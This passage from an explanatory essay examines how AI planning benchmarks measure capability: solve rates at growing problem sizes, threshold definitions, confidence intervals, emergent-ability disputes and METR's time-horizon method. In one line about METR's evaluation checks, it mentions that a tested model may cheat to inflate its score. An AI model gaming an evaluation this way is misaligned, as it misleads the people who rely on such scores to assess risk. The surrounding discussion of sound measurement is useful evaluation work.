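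Bohnet and colleagues describe the change as a switch from perfect plans to complete failure. That description fits those two sets, but not a third, in which mainly the number of towers and goal blocks grew. Five of Gemini's 14 valid plans on the third set were longer than necessary, including one that took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

A token limit could explain the drop. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step on problems it solved, and many of the failures used close to the largest number of tokens seen in the tests. But at that rate, a 500-step plan needs only about 23,500 tokens, which is little more than a third of the limit if the limit is the 65,536 that Corrêa and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the model must have used more tokens per step than usual before it reached the limit. It may have lost its place in the plan and used the remaining tokens trying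 to recover.

Rewording the problems changed which ones Gemini could solve, and the result is evidence against a fixed limit at 500 steps. The reworded version replaces blocks and towers with nodes and links but leaves the underlying problem unchanged. In this form, Gemini failed the simplest problem in the main set but solved six that it had failed as Blocksworld, including one with a 1,284-step plan.

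Models also still fail on some problems with as few as ten items. *DualWorldBench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can plan a robot's route for 5, 8 or 10 deliveries. The robot must collect each item before delivering it and can carry only a limited load, and walls can make the route between two nearby points long. The table shows results for models given both a written description and a map. A plan breaks no rules if every pickup and delivery in it is valid. The route length compares the plan with the best route for the items it delivered.

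| Model | Deliveries | Plans that break no rules | Route length compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 73.0% | 1.36 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 39.7% | 2.08 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 98.4% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 98.4% | 1.17 times |

Claude Opus 5 still completed 93.5% of the individual deliveries in the ten-item problems, so all-or-nothing scoring accounts for much of its drop. Across the models tested, most invalid plans had actions in the wrong order or contained errors about what the robot was carrying. General ability doesn't explain the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since Claude Opus 5 did better on PetriBench's hard questions at medium and high effort.

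In a text-only part of the benchmark, with up to 15 deliveries, solutions become more wasteful as the problems grow, as they do in the sliding puzzles. With five deliveries, Claude Opus 5 earned as much as a conventional solver that learned of new orders at the same time as the model, and finished about as quickly. With 15, it earned almost exactly as much as the solver but took 11% longer.

### Trips beyond ten cities

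The trips in NATURAL PLAN are now too small to show whether the curve for trip planning has shifted or flattened. None has more than ten cities, and Gemini 3 Flash solves nearly all of them. Its solve rate could still drop sharply soon after ten cities. The true rate at ten cities could be as low as 87%, which under the basic law would fall to 76% at 20 cities if errors accumulate with each city, or 56% if they accumulate with each pair of cities. The true rate may be higher, and trips may not follow either version of the law.

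The original generator draws on 48 cities, so researchers could create trips with 15, 20 or 30 cities without changing the task. They could also test each model at several levels of reasoning effort to see how much effort alone changes the solve rate at each problem size.

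## What a threshold size can and cannot show about a capability

In 2024, all five models that Zheng and colleagues tested on NATURAL PLAN solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips, with an answer counted only if it matched the stored itinerary exactly. That result applies to those models under that scoring rule, and it doesn't show that language models cannot plan for ten cities. A model that solved nine of the 200 trips did plan for ten cities nine times. Luck doesn't explain that, since a random order of ten cities is right about once in 3.6 million tries.

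A solve-rate curve measures a model with one prompt, one amount of reasoning and one set of problems, so a low solve rate on ten-city trips does not show that the model would fail on every such trip, whatever the prompt or amount of reasoning. Even a claim limited to the tested conditions depends on how researchers define the threshold, how many instances they test and which ones.

### One curve, four thresholds

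Suppose a model attempts 200 trips of each size, with these invented results.

| Cities | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 98% | 94% | 88% | 62% | 53% | 34% | 15% | 4% |

A threshold size reduces the curve to one number, which depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest size with a solve rate of at least 90% | 4 cities |
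| Steepest fall | between 5 and 6 cities |
| Largest size with a solve rate of at least 50% | 7 cities |
| First size with a solve rate below 5% | 10 cities |

All four thresholds describe the same model correctly, but they suit different users. A traveller who wants to book without checking the plan needs the 90% threshold or a stricter one. Someone with a plan checker can have the model attempt each trip many times, and so can use it for trips far larger than that threshold.

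Utsho and colleagues place the collapse threshold at the steepest fall in solve rate, so it also depends on the spacing of the tested sizes. If only 3, 5, 7 and 9 cities were tested, the threshold would lie between 7 and 9.

For their sliding puzzles, Cheng and Ling define a model's threshold as the longest tested length at which it solves at least 90% of the boards, provided it also does so at every shorter length. Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reach 40 moves, the longest in the main set. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches only 10, though its true threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 19 because the next tested length is 20. At 40 moves, 76.6% of its legal plans still reached the goal. A threshold of 10 therefore shows where the model stops being very reliable, but it solves most boards well past that length.

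### What 200 trips can show

If a model solves 10 of 200 trips, its measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. The invented model's 4% at ten cities has an interval of 2% to 8%, so its true rate there may be 5% or higher. Its 53% at seven cities has an interval of 46% to 60%, so the true rate may be below 50% and the 50% threshold could be six cities.

A score of zero also has a confidence interval. A model with a true solve rate of 6% would fail all 50 instances in a test about 5% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. With the 25 samples per size in the Apple experiments, a score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%.

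These calculations assume that the results are independent. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt and found that answers in the same reply tended to be right or wrong together. When models multiplied strings of symbols, this made the variance of the scores about five times as large as it would be for independent answers, so 100 problems gave about as much information as 20 independent ones. For a measured rate of 50%, that widens the interval from 40–60% to 30–70%.

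Repeated attempts at the same instance cause a similar problem. Cheng and Ling gave each model three attempts at each of 320 boards, but these 960 attempts provide less information about boards in general than single attempts at 960 boards would. They therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole boards, keeping the three attempts together. For the three models that never failed, this method gives an interval of 100% to 100%, because there are no failures to resample. Cheng and Ling warn that observing no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. With no failures on 320 boards, the true failure rate on boards of that kind could still be about 1%.

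### Two scores for the same model

Larger samples don't make solve rates comparable if two benchmarks contain different kinds of trip. Suppose a model solves 90% of ten-city trips when dated events fix most of the order of the cities, and 10% when they fix little of it. If benchmark A has 160 of the easier trips and 40 of the harder ones, and benchmark B has 40 easier and 160 harder, the model would solve 74% of A and 26% of B.

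| | Easy trips solved | Hard trips solved | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 144 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 74% |
| Benchmark B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 26% |

With a 50% threshold, the same model would count as able to plan ten-city trips on benchmark A but not on benchmark B, even though both benchmarks could accurately describe their instances as ten-city trips.

The same solve rate can also describe two different models. One model with a score of 50% might solve the same half of the trips on every attempt and never solve the rest. Another might solve each trip on half of its attempts. With a plan checker and ten tries per trip, the first would stay at 50%, while the second would solve 99.9% of the trips. Real models can fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent using GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert from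 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Floors, ceilings and the slope between them

Solve rates near 0% or 100% hide differences between models and can reverse a comparison of how fast two models get worse as problems grow. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) tested models on arithmetic word problems, varying the number of digits and the number of operations separately, with 100 questions for each combination. The table shows how many questions with six-digit numbers two models answered correctly when working in ordinary language.

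| Operations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 50 | 47 | 21 | 12 |

From two to four operations, where neither model had reached zero, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points per operation and the larger model's by 10.5. A straight line fitted to all five data points reverses the order, with drops of 8.2 points for the smaller model and 14.1 for the larger one, but only because the smaller model soon reached zero and could fall no further. In their main experiment, Liu and Ran fit the slope for operations only to the two-to-four range, and they warn that floors, ceilings and unequal starting levels can still distort the comparison.

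When a model solves nearly every problem in a benchmark, as Gemini 3 Flash did with trips of up to ten cities, the benchmark gives only a lower bound on the model's threshold size.

### Sudden gains as models grow

A related dispute concerns curves where the problem stays the same and the models get larger. Researchers reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had, at scales nobody had predicted. The reports caused concern partly because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

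Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. They start from the observation that a model's average loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. In their illustration, the loss per token is (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, where c is a constant and α is negative, so the chance of getting a token right is

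p = exp(−(N/c)<sup>α</sup>)

If tokens are independent, the p<sup>L</sup> law of accumulating errors applies again, but now L, the number of tokens in the answer, stays fixed while p rises. For a 20-token answer, the law gives these results.

| Chance of getting a token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
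| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by two at each step, but whole-answer accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 50-question test, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, and the third probably would too.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when only a fully correct answer counted. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need changing, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, although earlier tests had made them look unable to do the arithmetic at all.

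Their experiments also varied answer length, which connects the two kinds of curve. As answers grew from one token to five, accuracy fell approximately geometrically, while edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, or a multiple-choice metric that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with a metric that uses the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined. This suggests that the 92% figure doesn't merely reflect how common the two metrics are.

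### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions at intermediate points in training. It used three metrics: accuracy, the probability assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

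*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained in the same way, but from different random starting points, fell into two clusters by their scores on addition problems that test generalization to greater lengths. The clusters remained when performance was measured continuously, by the model's largest loss on any token of the answer. A jump in average accuracy may therefore partly reflect a growing share of training runs ending in the better cluster. Such a change is closer to what people usually mean by gaining an ability, though the evidence comes from small models trained on a narrow task.

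The method of detecting jumps can also be disputed. On BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total change in performance by the median step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

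The metric can create a jump, as it evidently did in the arithmetic tests, but it does not create every jump. A jump can also matter even when the metric creates it. A traveller whose itinerary includes one flight that doesn't exist can't complete the trip, even if the other eight flights are fine. For that traveller, a rise in whole-plan success from 1% to 80% is a real change, even if accuracy on each line improved smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly notes that the dispute depends on how a metric relates to mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form.

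Partial completion is more useful than the solve rate for forecasting, because it can show progress while the solve rate is still near zero. On the ten-delivery problems, for example, Claude Opus 5 completed nearly all the deliveries but produced a fully valid plan less than half the time. Its high completion rate suggests that fairly few repairs could make its solve rate much higher. The solve rate shows users how often a plan works as written.

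*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric, prompt or subset of the data, and whether an internal mechanism explains it. The same checks would be useful for a threshold size. If models fail beyond seven cities whether their plans are scored by exact match or by a plan checker, and still fail there with a reworded prompt and a different selection of trips, the threshold is much less likely to come from the choice of metric, prompt or trips.

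### Human working time as a measure of size

METR's measure of task length, the time a skilled person needs, avoids counting objects altogether. METR usually takes the geometric mean of several successful human attempts, then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log<sub>2</sub> t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, a reflects the agent's ability and b sets how fast p falls as t grows. The 50% time horizon, the t at which p is one half, is 2<sup>a/b</sup>. If a is 3, b is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 32 minutes and the 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

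Measuring a task by the time a person needs to do it, rather than by its number of cities or disks, allows comparison between tasks that have nothing countable in common. METR also excludes length that comes only from repetition, so it treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Many of the puzzles in this debate get longer in a similar way, by repeating a simple operation, although their steps depend on each other.

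The time people need for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also report that 29% of the task times are expert estimates, used because METR had no valid measurement of people doing the task.

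The fitted curve can also disagree with the raw results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

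Thresholds are also harder to measure for newer models. To locate a 50% threshold, a test needs tasks on both sides of it, and by January 2026 METR had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR notes on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

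The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is off by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by that factor too, so the doubling time stays the same.

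In the title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks, and recent models can complete some that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

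The choice of tasks matters as much here as it does for trips. Faisal reports a comparison by the writer Ramez Naam, who used figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on real-world tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes in OpenAI's figures and 9 minutes in Google DeepMind's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Real work often lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks, so both sets of figures could be right about the tasks they cover.

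### Reading a score near zero

METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. In these evaluations a low score is reassuring, but a faulty setup could also produce one. METR therefore first tries each model on a small development set, where it chooses the software that gives the model its tools and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. Afterwards it checks whether the model had too few tokens, which could make the score too low, and whether the model cheated, which could make the score too high.

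A single success is stronger evidence about a capability than a single failure. If a model produces a valid plan for a ten-city trip without copying or guessing it, that proves the model can produce such a plan under some conditions. A failed attempt shows only that it did not do so under the conditions tested. A run of failures should lower our confidence in the model's capability more if a capable model would rarely fail in the same setup.

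Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a model without it always scores near zero. If a faulty prompt or a tight limit would also make a capable model score near zero 30% of the time, a near-zero score lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 23%. If checks on the setup reduce that 30% to 5%, the same score lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%.

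Changing the setup can greatly change a model's score. On Liu and Ran's hardest questions, with six operations on six-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-27B answered 21 of 100 correctly in ordinary language and 92 when it wrote a short program in the language Lean for a computer to run. Qwen3-0.6B went from none to four. The Lean results show that Qwen3.5-27B usually understood which operations the problem called for, which could not be known from its score of 21 alone. They don't show that the models could calculate the answers unaided, because the computer did the arithmetic. GPT-5.4's low score on trips is similarly ambiguous, because it may reflect the unstated rule about flight days.

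A low score is much better evidence about the setup that produced it than about what models can do in general. A company that plans to use a model with the same prompt, tools and limits can rely on the score if its problems resemble those in the test. Showing that models cannot do something requires failures across several prompts, with higher reasoning effort and repeated attempts, and also with a code interpreter if the claim covers models with tools.

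### What a benchmark report should disclose

A benchmark report should give the solve rate at each size, with the number of distinct instances, the number of attempts at each one and an uncertainty interval that accounts for repeated attempts. If it gives a threshold size, it should state the solve rate that defines it, the sizes tested and whether the threshold lies between two widely spaced sizes or beyond the largest. Readers also need to know what else changes with size, such as how many dates are fixed and how many valid answers an instance has, because another benchmark with the same number of cities may differ in these ways.

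The setup needs the same detail because the exact model version, prompt, reasoning effort, token limit, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule can each change the curve. A partial score, such as the number of stays and flights placed correctly, would show progress that the solve rate doesn't measure. Publishing the models' full answers would let others rescore them with a different checker and find out why the models failed.

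A report could replace "the model cannot plan for ten cities" with "the model matched the stored itinerary on 10 of 200 ten-city trips (95% interval 3% to 9%), with one attempt per trip, five solved examples, no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens."
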